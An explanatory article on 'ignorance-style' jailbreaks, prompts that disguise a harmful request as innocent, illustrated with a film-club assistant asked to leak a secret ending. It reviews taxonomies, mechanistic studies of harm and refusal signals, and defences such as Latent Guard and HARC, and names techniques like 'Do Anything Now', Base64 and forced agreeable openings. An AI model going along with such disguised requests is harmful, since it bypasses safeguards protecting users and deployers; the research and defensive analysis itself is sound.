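# Ignorance-style jailbreak prompts: innocent framings that hide harm from a language model, and defence prompts against them

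## What is an ignorance-style prompt?

An ignorance-style prompt is a message to an AI chatbot that makes a harmful request look innocent. The user may claim not to know any better, or may word the request so that nothing in it sounds harmful. Such prompts are a type of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards exist to prevent. They take no technical skill to write, and they imitate the everyday questions of people who honestly admit they don't know something.

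### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its knowledge, including knowledge that nobody would want it to pass on. In a later stage, people compare candidate answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to refuse certain kinds of request. It uses far less data than pretraining. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that no set of preference examples could feasibly cover everything in the pretraining data.

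The model receives more text than the user types. The text starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or the company deploying the model and which users normally do not see. The user's messages and the model's answers follow in turn, separated by special markers. This fixed layout is called the chat template, and the model processes the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens. When a user writes that they are new to a subject, the model usually has no other evidence of whether that is true.

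*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The attacker can use only the chat window and cannot see the model's internals or change the system prompt. The framing of a prompt is the story, role or purpose wrapped around the request. Its underlying goal is what the answer would let the user do once the framing is removed. An ignorance-style prompt changes the framing of P but keeps its underlying goal.

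Many jailbreaks keep P intact inside P′. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes them as a sum, p + q, where p is reusable jailbreak text and q is the malicious question that follows it. Innocent framings often can't be split this way because the disguise rewrites the question itself. The resulting prompt may not contain any sentence that the model would refuse on its own.

### Whose ignorance?

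"Ignorance" can refer to the user or the model. In some prompts, the user pretends, for example, not to know that the request is sensitive, or to know nothing about the subject and want to stay out of trouble. In others, the wording keeps the model from detecting that its answer would do harm.

Suppose a film club has an assistant on its website, and the system prompt prohibits only one thing, revealing how Friday's film ends. The film is a mystery about a forged will, and the last scene reveals that the family lawyer forged it. A user who wants to know the ending early could try several ways to get it from the assistant.

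He could ask outright who forged the will. This question names the forbidden fact and gives no reason for wanting it, and a model that follows its instructions will refuse to answer.

He could say that he hasn't seen the film, has to introduce it on Friday, and would hate to ruin it for anybody, then ask which facts he should avoid mentioning. The request now combines ignorance with a considerate purpose. A full, literal answer would tell him not to mention that the lawyer forged the will.

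Or he could paste in a plot summary for the club newsletter and ask the assistant to check it for mistakes. In the summary he writes that the gardener is the forger, which is a guess. A thorough proofreader would correct him by naming the real forger.

The film, the prohibition, the underlying goal and the fact to be withheld are the same in each prompt. The avoidance question changes how the user describes himself and his reasons. The request is still openly about the ending, since anyone who asks what would spoil a film has brought up spoilers. The summary check changes the task. The user claims no ignorance and, if anything, poses as someone who knows the plot. His message doesn't mention endings or secrets, and the model reveals the forbidden fact as a by-product of correcting an error.

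So a user can feign ignorance without the model being ignorant of anything. With the avoidance question, the model may detect that its answer contains the ending but answer anyway because the purpose sounds responsible. In the summary check, the user doesn't feign ignorance, but the model may fail to connect proofreading with the prohibition. Both can happen at once, as when a user claims to be hopeless at following plots and asks for a list of the characters with a line on what each of them did. The user is feigning ignorance, and the request also looks like a routine task.

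If the model does not internally register a request as harmful, the fault is called recognition failure. If it registers the harm and still does not refuse, the fault is called refusal suppression. (Wei and colleagues use "refusal suppression" more narrowly, for a prompt that forbids the usual wording of a refusal.) The wording of a prompt makes one or the other more likely, but it can't establish which has occurred. The answer can't either, because it would read the same in both cases.

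Even if the man really is introducing the film, he would send the same message, and a full answer would still break the club's rule. The assistant could help him and keep the secret by advising him to stop at the reading of the will, since he doesn't need to reveal the secret to introduce the film. Many real requests are harder to handle because an honest purpose does require the forbidden detail.

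The film club is untypical in that its rule is in the system prompt, whereas a model's refusal to help with a crime comes mainly from training. Attackers try the same disguises on both. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. Some of their nine tasks called for harmful information, and one was to extract a word that the system prompt told the model not to reveal, like the film ending. Wrapping the request in a benign context was the only technique used in at least one successful attack on every task.

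### Where published classifications put it

Five classifications of jailbreaks published between 2023 and 2026 cover most of what an ignorance-style prompt does, but they spread it across several categories, none of which is called ignorance.

The closest match for a user who feigns ignorance is a category that Yu and colleagues call disguised intent. They collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and websites and sorted them into five categories. Disguised intent covers prompts that present a harmful request as harmless, by claiming it is for research or testing or by passing it off as a joke. Giarrusso and colleagues have a category called benign context framing, which they note is equivalent. It covers requests set in a scenario that seems less risky, such as academic research or a controlled experiment. They group it with role play in a family of impersonation attacks and fictional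 scenarios, one of seven families in their scheme.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) categorises these prompts differently. Its "scenario nesting" places a harmful intent inside a fictional, educational, role-play or administrative setting, so that the request looks benign or justified by its context. Its "persuasion and deception" uses psychological triggers, including appeals to authority, reverse psychology and feigned helpfulness. Feigned helpfulness is similar to feigned ignorance, except that the user poses as somebody doing good rather than somebody who doesn't know. The man with the avoidance question does both, which is probably what makes him convincing.

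That combination has a precedent in a user study by Yu and colleagues, who asked 92 people to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half of the participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking as low. The researchers gave nobody example prompts. Some of the novices used a pattern that was missing from the forum collection, in which the user presents the request as a way of keeping people safe. The researchers named it "protective imperative". In one version, the user asks for examples of the forbidden material so that he can learn to recognise it, which has the same structure as asking which facts to avoid. Yu and colleagues found the novices' prompts more varied than those of the self-described experts, who mostly imitated known jailbreaks. They suggest that the novices knew fewer jailbreaks to copy.

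*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the oldest of the five papers, deals most clearly with the model's side of ignorance. It sorts 78 prompts into three types. Privilege escalation prompts try to break the restrictions directly. Pretending prompts change the context of a conversation but keep its intention, and the model remains aware that it is answering the question. Attention shifting prompts change both context and intention, so the model may be unaware that it is giving a prohibited answer. By these definitions, the avoidance question is a case of pretending, and the summary check is close to attention shifting.

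This distinction is useful, but the remarks about awareness are conjecture. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT from outside, and they acknowledge that a closed system gives outsiders little access to its mechanisms. Attention shifting is also not the same as innocent wording, since it includes requests to translate a text or run a program, which need not sound innocent.

Giarrusso and colleagues would put the summary check in another family, goal-conflicting attacks. That family includes instruction masking, in which the attacker asks the model to summarise, rephrase or add detail to a harmful text. They call rephrasing a request while keeping its intent "semantic rewriting" and put it under encoding and obfuscation. Ignorance-style prompts therefore fall into at least three of the seven families. The scheme sorts jailbreaks by technique, rather than by what the user pretends not to know or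 what the model fails to notice, so this spread is not a fault.

The classifications also give rough, seemingly conflicting estimates of how common these prompts are. Disguised intent accounts for only 10 of the 448 prompts that Yu and colleagues gathered, and those 10 are short, averaging about 40 words against 293 for the whole collection. In Rome, benign context framing was the technique that students most often used by itself, in 51 of 1,364 conversations, and they combined it with other techniques in a further 240. The likely reason for the difference is that people use forums to share templates that work for any question, while a disguise written for one request is hardly worth posting. Counts based on forum posts therefore probably understate how often people use innocent framings in practice.

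### Encoded text, optimised suffixes and commands

Much of the research on jailbreaks concerns prompts that no reader would take for an innocent question. Some attackers disguise the request by writing it in a cipher or in Base64 (a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits), or by translating it into a language that safety training barely covered. Others leave the harmful request in plain view and append an optimised suffix, a string of tokens that a search algorithm has found to make compliance more likely. These suffixes are often gibberish, and Peláez-González and colleagues note that a filter that measures how improbable a text is can easily detect unreadable ones. Other prompts command the model to ignore its rules, or tell it that it is now in a privileged mode where the rules no longer apply. The best known, "Do Anything Now", has the model play a character without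 restrictions.

An ignorance-style prompt has none of these marks. It is ordinary prose that anybody can write in a minute, without a search program or access to the model's internals. Perhaps the sharpest difference is that it doesn't mention rules, since an innocent person wouldn't know there was a rule to break. Someone who asks which facts to avoid, unlike someone who tells a model to disregard its guidelines, hasn't conceded that the guidelines forbid what he wants. A filter built to catch gibberish, ciphers or defiant instructions will miss such a prompt, so a defence has to work from what the request means.

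The line between ignorance-style prompts and other techniques is not always clear. Wei and colleagues count replacing a sensitive word with a synonym, such as "pilfer" for "steal", as a form of obfuscation, in the same list as Pig Latin and Morse code. But a whole request reworded this way reads as harmless, which makes it an ignorance-style prompt by any reasonable definition. A workable test is whether the reader has to decode the text, which "pilfer" doesn't require, or is meant to take it at face value. Attackers also mix techniques. Most of the conversations from Rome had more than one label, so a claim of innocence may well come with a role-play or a command.

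### Two explanations from 2023

Later work on why safety training lets such prompts through still starts from two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which are now outdated.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker exploits the conflict with a prompt that forces the model either to do the forbidden thing or to give a response that its other training strongly penalised. In one demonstration, the attacker tells the model to open its answer with a particular cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages a model from refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would be very unlikely to follow that phrase in the texts the model learned from, so the model goes on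 to give the forbidden answer. Wei and colleagues tested the phrase's effect by replacing it with a plain "Hello!", and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers that the original version had produced.

The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Base64 is the standard example. Large models learn it in pretraining well enough to follow instructions written in it, but the safety examples probably contained nothing so unnatural. The model therefore understands a harmful request in Base64 and answers it instead of refusing.

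Later authors have mostly classified innocent framings as a form of competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues illustrate competing objectives with a harmful request disguised as an educational inquiry. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts requests that claim an educational or research purpose in the same category, on the grounds that the claim stimulates the model's drive to be helpful and so weakens the safety constraint by comparison. Neither classification has much evidence behind it. Peláez-González and colleagues argue from a diagram of training data, in which competing objectives occupy the region where answers are both helpful and harmful. The experiments in the 2026 paper concern mismatched generalisation instead.

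The assignment is reasonable for stated purposes. The man who must introduce Friday's film resembles the many careful people the model was trained to help, and his purpose gives it more reason to help him. But the fit is looser than with the cheerful opening phrase, because the assistant could give a useful answer to the avoidance question without revealing the ending. A stated purpose makes the model more likely to give the full answer, but it doesn't make refusal difficult in the way that a half-written agreement does.

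The assignment looks wrong for reworded requests. If the summary check gets the assistant to reveal the ending, the likelier reason is that the examples that taught it to keep secrets were questions about them, not proofreading tasks. This is mismatched generalisation, but a milder form than Base64, because the text is natural and only the pairing of this task with this secret is new. Peláez-González and colleagues would add a third possibility, lack of robustness, where training included too few examples of some kinds of harmful content for refusals to hold when the wording changes slightly. They put automated paraphrasing in this category. For a request in plain English, it is hard to draw the line between too few training examples and none.

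An innocent framing can thus fall under either explanation, depending on whether it supplies a good reason or removes the signs of harm. Under competing objectives, the model detects the harm internally but something outweighs it, whereas under mismatched generalisation it may never detect the harm. The model's answers alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, and Wei and colleagues, who used GPT-4 and Claude through a chat interface, had only the answers.

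## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and answer anyway?

A harmful request that sounds innocent can get past a model because the model doesn't recognise the harm (recognition failure) or because it recognises the harm but answers anyway (refusal suppression). The answer reads the same either way. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the difference in the numbers it computes before it writes anything. That limits them to open models, whose developers publish the weights, and most of this research uses fairly small ones from the Llama and Qwen families.

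Both seem to happen. When a story or persona surrounds a harmful request but leaves it visible, the model usually detects the harm but doesn't refuse. When the user rewords the request itself, the model sometimes doesn't detect the harm. The evidence on rewording is thinner and harder to interpret. None of these studies isolates the effect of a user claiming ignorance.

### Hidden states and directions

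A language model processes text in a series of layers, about 30 in models of this size. At each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token, which researchers call the token's hidden state. The next layer updates the list by adding two terms. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the network term comes from a small neural network that works on the token's own state. For token t at layer l:

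h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + attention(t, l) + network(t, l)

Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can reflect only the text up to and including that token. The last token of a request is therefore the first point where the model has processed the whole request.

A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for a direction in that space along which the points shift when some property of the text changes. Their usual method, the difference of means, is to collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average each group's hidden states at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other.

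The film club could study how its assistant represents questions about endings by recording hidden states for a hundred questions about how films end and a hundred about tickets and opening times. If each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages for the two groups were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the difference would be the direction (4, 0). Only the first number tracks the property, so a new question with the state (4, 3) looks like a question about an ending, because 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. But the method can't establish what that property is. If the questions about endings were also longer, the direction might track length.

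Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used this method on Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, where the last number gives the model's size in billions of parameters, its adjustable weights. They read the hidden states at two positions. One, written "inst" here, is the last token of the user's instruction. The other, "post", is the last token of the chat template before the model's answer. At any given layer:

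harmfulness direction = mean of h(inst) over harmful requests − mean of h(inst) over harmless requests

refusal direction = mean of h(post) over refused requests − mean of h(post) over accepted requests

The model refused most of the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, so both directions came from much the same two groups of prompts and differ mainly in token position. A direction that separates these groups could represent harm, refusal or some difference in tone, so Zhao and colleagues needed further experiments to justify the labels.

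### Harm at the end of the request, refusal after it

They looked at harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Models can refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word. Llama 3, for example, wouldn't explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

For each of these prompts, Zhao and colleagues checked which group its hidden state resembled more. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

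score = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless requests)

A positive score means the prompt is grouped with the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the instruction, most harmful requests that the model accepted had positive scores and most harmless requests that it refused had negative ones, so the grouping followed harm rather than the model's response. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the grouping followed refusal. This happened in all three models, although in Llama 2 the strong refusal signal appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried the neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mismatched prompt by harm in every model. The models also refused less often when the template tokens were missing, which fits the idea that much of the refusal signal forms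 at those tokens.

The two directions are largely unrelated. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1. For comparison, the average similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for the hidden states of refused requests and −0.14 for those of accepted requests.

### The reply inversion task

A model may not use a pattern found in its hidden states, so researchers test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and watching how its output changes. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them, and with the refusal direction it refused up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on Llama 2 and Qwen2. These refusals can't separate the two concepts, because a model may refuse either because it now treats the request as harmful or because the steering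 has pushed it straight towards the wording of a refusal.

The reply inversion task gives these two possibilities different outputs. It works like this:

1. The researchers take a harmless request and add a question after it, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without steering, the model answers "No".
3. They run the model again and add the harmfulness direction to the hidden states.
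4. They run it once more with the refusal direction instead.
5. They repeat the procedure with harmful requests, for which the normal answer is "Certainly", and subtract the directions instead of adding them.

Harm and refusal usually both make a model more likely to decline, but they favour opposite answers when the model is asked whether a request is harmful. "No" is a typical way to start a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. Adding a direction that represents harm should therefore change "No" to "Certainly", while adding one that represents only the act of refusing should leave the answer as "No".

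Qwen2 behaved accordingly. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other wordings of the question gave the same pattern, as did Llama 3.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. They did so because the refusal direction had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. A push towards "No" at the moment of answering could hide a change in the model's judgement, so the steady "No" is weak evidence that its judgement stayed the same. The request-only test is arguably better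 evidence, because the refusal direction barely changed the model's verdict on harm there. The harmfulness direction did change that verdict, which is the main reason to treat the hidden state at the end of a request as a measure of whether the model has registered harm.

But the harmfulness direction varies with the category of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues ran the inversion task on requests from that category. When they subtracted the category's own direction, the model answered "No" to all of the requests. It did so for 32% when they subtracted the direction for political campaigning, and for 52% when they subtracted an average over all categories. A measure built from common kinds of harm may therefore miss an unusual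 one.

### What persuasion does to the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues used these scores, averaged over all layers, to examine successful jailbreaks. These jailbreaks included optimised suffixes, templates that wrap a harmful request in a role or a story, and persuasion prompts, which are requests reworded using human persuasion techniques. The persuasion prompts are the closest to ignorance-style prompts. One example presents a harmful request as a thought exercise about defence, with an assurance that the discussion is purely educational.

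With suffixes and templates, the refusal score was generally negative but the harm score often stayed high, which is the pattern of refusal suppression. With persuasion, the harm score was negative in some cases, meaning the model had represented a harmful request as harmless.

Latent Guard, a detector they built, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It flags a request whenever the model's own harm score is positive, and needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to calculate the averages. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safeguard classifier, on persuasion prompts that had already jailbroken each model.

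| Model jailbroken | Detected by Latent Guard | Missed by Latent Guard | Detected by Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 41.6% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 65.0% | 35.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 75.0% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

The low figures for Llama Guard 3 show how little harm a separate model trained to find it detects in these prompts. The models that gave the forbidden answers had often detected more. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, most of the successful persuasion prompts still had a positive harm score, which suggests that even carefully rewritten requests can succeed by suppressing refusal.

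The missed prompts may be cases of recognition failure. They range from a quarter of the successes in Qwen2 to well over half in Llama 2, so recognition failure could be common. But these figures probably overestimate it, because the detector can miss harm that the model has recognised. Latent Guard's cut-off of zero is a default, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best value may be different. The detector also depends heavily on its examples. On a set of texts that OpenAI uses to evaluate moderation systems, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5% of the sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added a few examples of that kind, it detected 94.1%. Qwen2 itself had not changed; its hidden states already distinguished that content from harmless text, but the detector's original averages did not capture the difference.

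The opposite error is also possible, if a positive harm score reflects alarming words instead of a harmful purpose. This is probably a smaller problem, because Latent Guard cleared between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, even though those requests are full of alarming words.

Persuasion prompts weren't always the hardest to detect. Latent Guard caught every successful template jailbreak in the two Llama models but only 53.5% in Qwen2, a smaller share than it caught of the persuasion prompts. So whether a prompt disguises its request doesn't always show whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and answered anyway.

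### When the harmful request stays visible

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled test of framings that leave the harmful request intact. It pairs each harmful request with a benign twin that has the same topic, grammatical form and output format but no harmful goal, and puts both into the same roleplay wrapper of persona, scenario and task instructions. Subtracting the twins' average hidden state from that of the harmful requests largely cancels out the topic and the wrapper. This deals with the problem of the longer questions in the film club example much better than comparing two unrelated sets of prompts.

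Their measure is how much of the original contrast survives when both requests are inside the wrapper:

surviving contrast = (wrapped contrast · unwrapped contrast) / (length of unwrapped contrast)²

The dot is the dot product, which measures how far one vector extends along another. A result near 1 means the contrast is as strong along that direction with the wrapper as without it, and a result near 0 means almost none of it remains. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated this over the tokens of the request and again over the template tokens that open the answer.

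In successful attacks, the contrast stayed strong at the request and weakened where the answer begins. Where the two outcomes could be compared, the contrast at the start of the answer was weaker for requests the model stopped refusing than for those it still refused. Adding the missing part of the contrast back at that point restored refusals. This result matters more than the measurement because it shows that the change in the hidden states helps cause the compliance. The general pattern held across three model families and four wrappers.

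When a user asks a forbidden question openly and surrounds it with a claim of innocence, the request stays in place, as it does in these wrappers. Refusal suppression is therefore the better guess for such a prompt, including the film club's avoidance question, but it is only a guess because the wrappers are roleplay and nobody in them claims ignorance. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a component with little effect alone can matter a great deal when the others are present. If this is also true of claims of ignorance, testing one alone would underestimate its effect within a scenario.

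### Personas compared with rewritten requests

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a persona with a rewritten request, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The persona was "Do Anything Now". The rewriting was done with PAIR, an automated method in which a second language model rephrases a harmful request until the target answers it. The study also included CodeAttack, which hides a request in a programming task.

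In Llama, the persona prompts activated the harmfulness direction and suppressed the refusal direction, much like the roleplay wrappers. The rewritten prompts produced a negative harm signal and an active refusal signal. The code prompts activated neither direction and looked much like benign ones. Chua and colleagues suggest that the harm signal went negative because the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded content, which the model treats as less harmful than an ordinary benign prompt. An ignorance-style prompt framed as a responsible question is meant to have this effect.

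Their account of Qwen is less consistent. In one passage, the persona and the rewritten prompts have moderate to high values on both directions, with the persona nearer to ordinary harmful requests. In another, rewriting made the harm signal negative in Qwen as well. The contrast between framing and rewording is clearest in Llama.

They also looked at what happens after the model starts to write, which requires a new pair of directions. They averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text: harmful answers, benign answers and refusals. The models wouldn't normally produce the harmful answers, so the researchers obtained them by removing the refusal direction while the model ran. Then:

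harmfulness direction in the answer = mean over harmful answers − mean over benign answers

refusal direction in the answer = mean over refusals − mean over harmful answers

Along these directions, the answers to the persona prompts and the rewritten prompts grouped with ordinary harmful answers. The harm signal was missing while the model read a rewritten request but appeared while it wrote the answer. Even the code prompts produced a moderate signal during the answer. In the film club example, an assistant that doesn't connect a proofreading task with the secret might notice the problem as it types the lawyer's name.

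The refusal signal rose too, and Chua and colleagues conclude that it rose too late to change the course of the answer. That is plausible, but their plot doesn't show the timing, because it takes each type of attack at the token where the signal peaks. The harmfulness signal may also be limited evidence that the model recognises harm. Its direction in the answer comes from comparing harmful and benign text, so it is bound to respond when harmful text appears. Still, the model's hidden states indicate harm by then, even if they didn't when it read the request, which is a reason to screen answers as well as requests.

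### Training the model to connect harm with refusal

A model might resist jailbreaks that remove only one of the two signals if it learns to activate both together. Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling (HARC) is a training method based on this idea. It adjusts a set of added weights, about 1% of the model's size, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

At a selected layer, let a be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction. Let b be the similarity between the hidden state at the end of the template and the refusal direction. On a harmful prompt, the training penalty (the "loss", which training tries to reduce) is:

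loss on a harmful prompt = max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

Here m is a target that Chua and colleagues set at 0.5. If a prompt gives a = −0.1 and b = 0.3, the penalty is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. It reaches zero only when both similarities are at least 0.5, so a strong refusal signal can't compensate for a missing harm signal. On a harmless prompt the penalty runs the other way:

loss on a harmless prompt = max(0, a) + max(0, b)

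The same penalties apply to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, measured along the directions found there. This is meant to catch requests whose harm shows up in the model's hidden states only once it starts writing. One of the two remaining training terms rewards the model for explicitly refusing harmful prompts, and the other keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

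The loss raises the signals a and b separately on the same harmful prompts. No term ties them together directly, so their coupling is a by-product. After training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the layers concerned, and both the persona and the rewritten prompts had moved towards the region of ordinary harmful requests.

Chua and colleagues tested the result with four attacks on 100 harmful requests: PAIR, persuasion prompts, nested fiction and CodeAttack. The average "attack success rate" fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen, a factor of about 4.7 in each. To calculate this rate, they had a judge model score every answer from 1 to 5, then rescaled the average score to run from 0 to 1. It therefore isn't the share of attempts that succeeded. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers complied fully or that all of them complied halfway.

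Scores fell most for attacks that reword a request. For persuasion prompts, the score fell from 0.655 to 0.010 in Llama and from 0.728 to 0.040 in Qwen. For PAIR, it fell from 0.470 to 0.060 in Llama and from 0.748 to 0.140 in Qwen. The score for CodeAttack fell less, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. The four attacks did not include the "Do Anything Now" persona, for which the diagnosis of refusal suppression was clearest, so the change measured inside the model for that persona can't be compared with a change in the model's answers.

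Chua and colleagues also trained versions without the coupling losses, using only the refusal examples and the term that protects harmless answers. Averaged over PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack, this simpler training lowered Llama's score from 0.492 to 0.233, and the full method lowered it to 0.120. Qwen's score fell from 0.631 to 0.400 with the simpler training and to 0.173 with the full method. Ordinary refusal training therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The coupling losses made a clearer difference on persuasion prompts, where they lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.010 in Llama and from 0.360 to 0.040 in Qwen. This is fairly good evidence that the link between harm and refusal is part of what goes wrong with disguised requests. It is weaker evidence that the models saw the harm and answered anyway, since training on the harm signal could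 also have taught them to recognise harm they used to miss.

Chua and colleagues say CodeAttack resists their method because the loss can only amplify a signal that already exists. The formula doesn't support this. A cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles, so the loss would push strongly on a prompt with no signal if that prompt were in the training set. The training set had no CodeAttack prompts, and it is more likely that ordinary harmful requests taught the model little about requests written as code. An innocent wording unlike anything in the training set might get past the defence for the same reason. The method also hasn't been tested against an adaptive attacker, and anyone with access to the weights can undo it with about 160 harmful training examples.

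### Where the two-signal account falls short

In Llama, the rewritten prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was active. If they succeeded because the harm signal was missing, the refusal signal should have been missing too, since the model would have detected nothing to refuse. Chua and colleagues say at one point that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the answer begins, but this doesn't fit their own result for PAIR.

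The signal may have been present but too weak to outweigh whatever favoured an answer. Or the direction may not represent the decision to refuse as closely as its name implies. Chua and colleagues obtained it by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts at the end of the template, so a prompt on a sensitive subject might score highly without bringing the model any closer to refusing. Their measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, something associated with refusal was active, so a successful rewritten prompt isn't a clear case of the model failing to recognise harm.

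A direction is also limited to linear features. A linear detector multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can't count a feature as a warning in one context and as reassurance in another. A mention of beginners or safety might well be such a feature. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared linear detectors with small neural networks, which don't have this restriction. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained both types of detector, called probes, to predict from the hidden state of a prompt's final token whether the attempt would succeed. They used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

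The probes predicted jailbreak success with more than 80% accuracy in three models and at least 70% in the other two when the test prompts came from attack methods used in training. When Kirch and colleagues left an attack method out of training, accuracy on that method often fell below random guessing, for both linear and non-linear probes. A probe trained to predict when persona prompts succeed may therefore be no use on innocent rewordings.

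Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models, and the non-linear probes had a larger effect than the linear ones. Without steering, the models complied with an average of 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Steering towards compliance raised this to 27.8% with the linear probe and 41.0% with a non-linear probe, a small neural network. Steering away from compliance lowered it to 15.2% with the linear probe and 4.8% with the neural network. So linear probes poorly capture some of the features that affect whether a model complies.

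These probes, though, predict whether a jailbreak will work, not whether the model has registered harm. The study doesn't show that the prompts Latent Guard missed contained a hidden, non-linear harm signal, but it does make the lack of a linear signal less conclusive evidence that the model missed the harm. This objection applies less to the positive findings. If steering along a direction changes a model's verdict on harm or restores its refusals, that direction has some influence, even if it is incomplete.

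It is also unclear how well the account applies to larger models. Zhao and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and warn that their findings may not generalise. Chua and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. In the larger Llama, the separation between the directions varied with depth in much the same way as in the small one. Their training also worked at this scale, lowering the average attack score from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen. But the plots showing that personas suppress refusal and rewriting suppresses harm come from the 8B and 7B models. It is not yet known whether large models detect the harm in disguised requests more often than small ones, and none of these studies could examine the internals of the closed models that most people use.

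Even two models of the same size can differ by chance in which jailbreak prompts they fail to refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 pretraining runs of a model with 1 billion parameters. They gave each one safety training twice, changing only the random order of the examples, and measured how often every model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

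That is still substantial agreement, so a broad difference between framing a request and rewording it could well hold across runs. The details are less dependable. In only 27% of pairs of models with different pretraining seeds did the same attack template, out of 91, work best on both. Chang and colleagues measured refusals, not hidden states, and their models were much smaller than those Zhao, Chua and their colleagues examined. But each of those larger models came from a single pretraining run, so some of what the researchers found inside them, such as the differences between Llama and Qwen, may be due to chance in that run.

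## How often do innocent framings work, and how is success measured?

Published success rates for innocent framings range from a few per cent to more than half, and much of that range comes from how researchers count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion prompts, which are closely related to ignorance-style prompts, on three small open models. One judge scored 52.7% of the cases as successes, and another scored 6.7%.

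People get forbidden answers with innocent framings, sometimes knowing little about jailbreaking. How often the framings work on current models is much less certain, partly because the judge scoring the answers has to recognise a disguised harm that the model may have missed.

### What goes into the rate

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge scores as having produced the forbidden answer. Suppose the film club wants to know how well its assistant keeps secrets. It picks 100 films, writes a plain question about the ending of each, and then turns each question into an avoidance question like the one about the forged will. It decides how many times to send each one, and a person or program judges whether the answers gave the ending away. The club also needs a threshold for doubtful cases, such as an answer that reveals that the forger was someone the family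 trusted.

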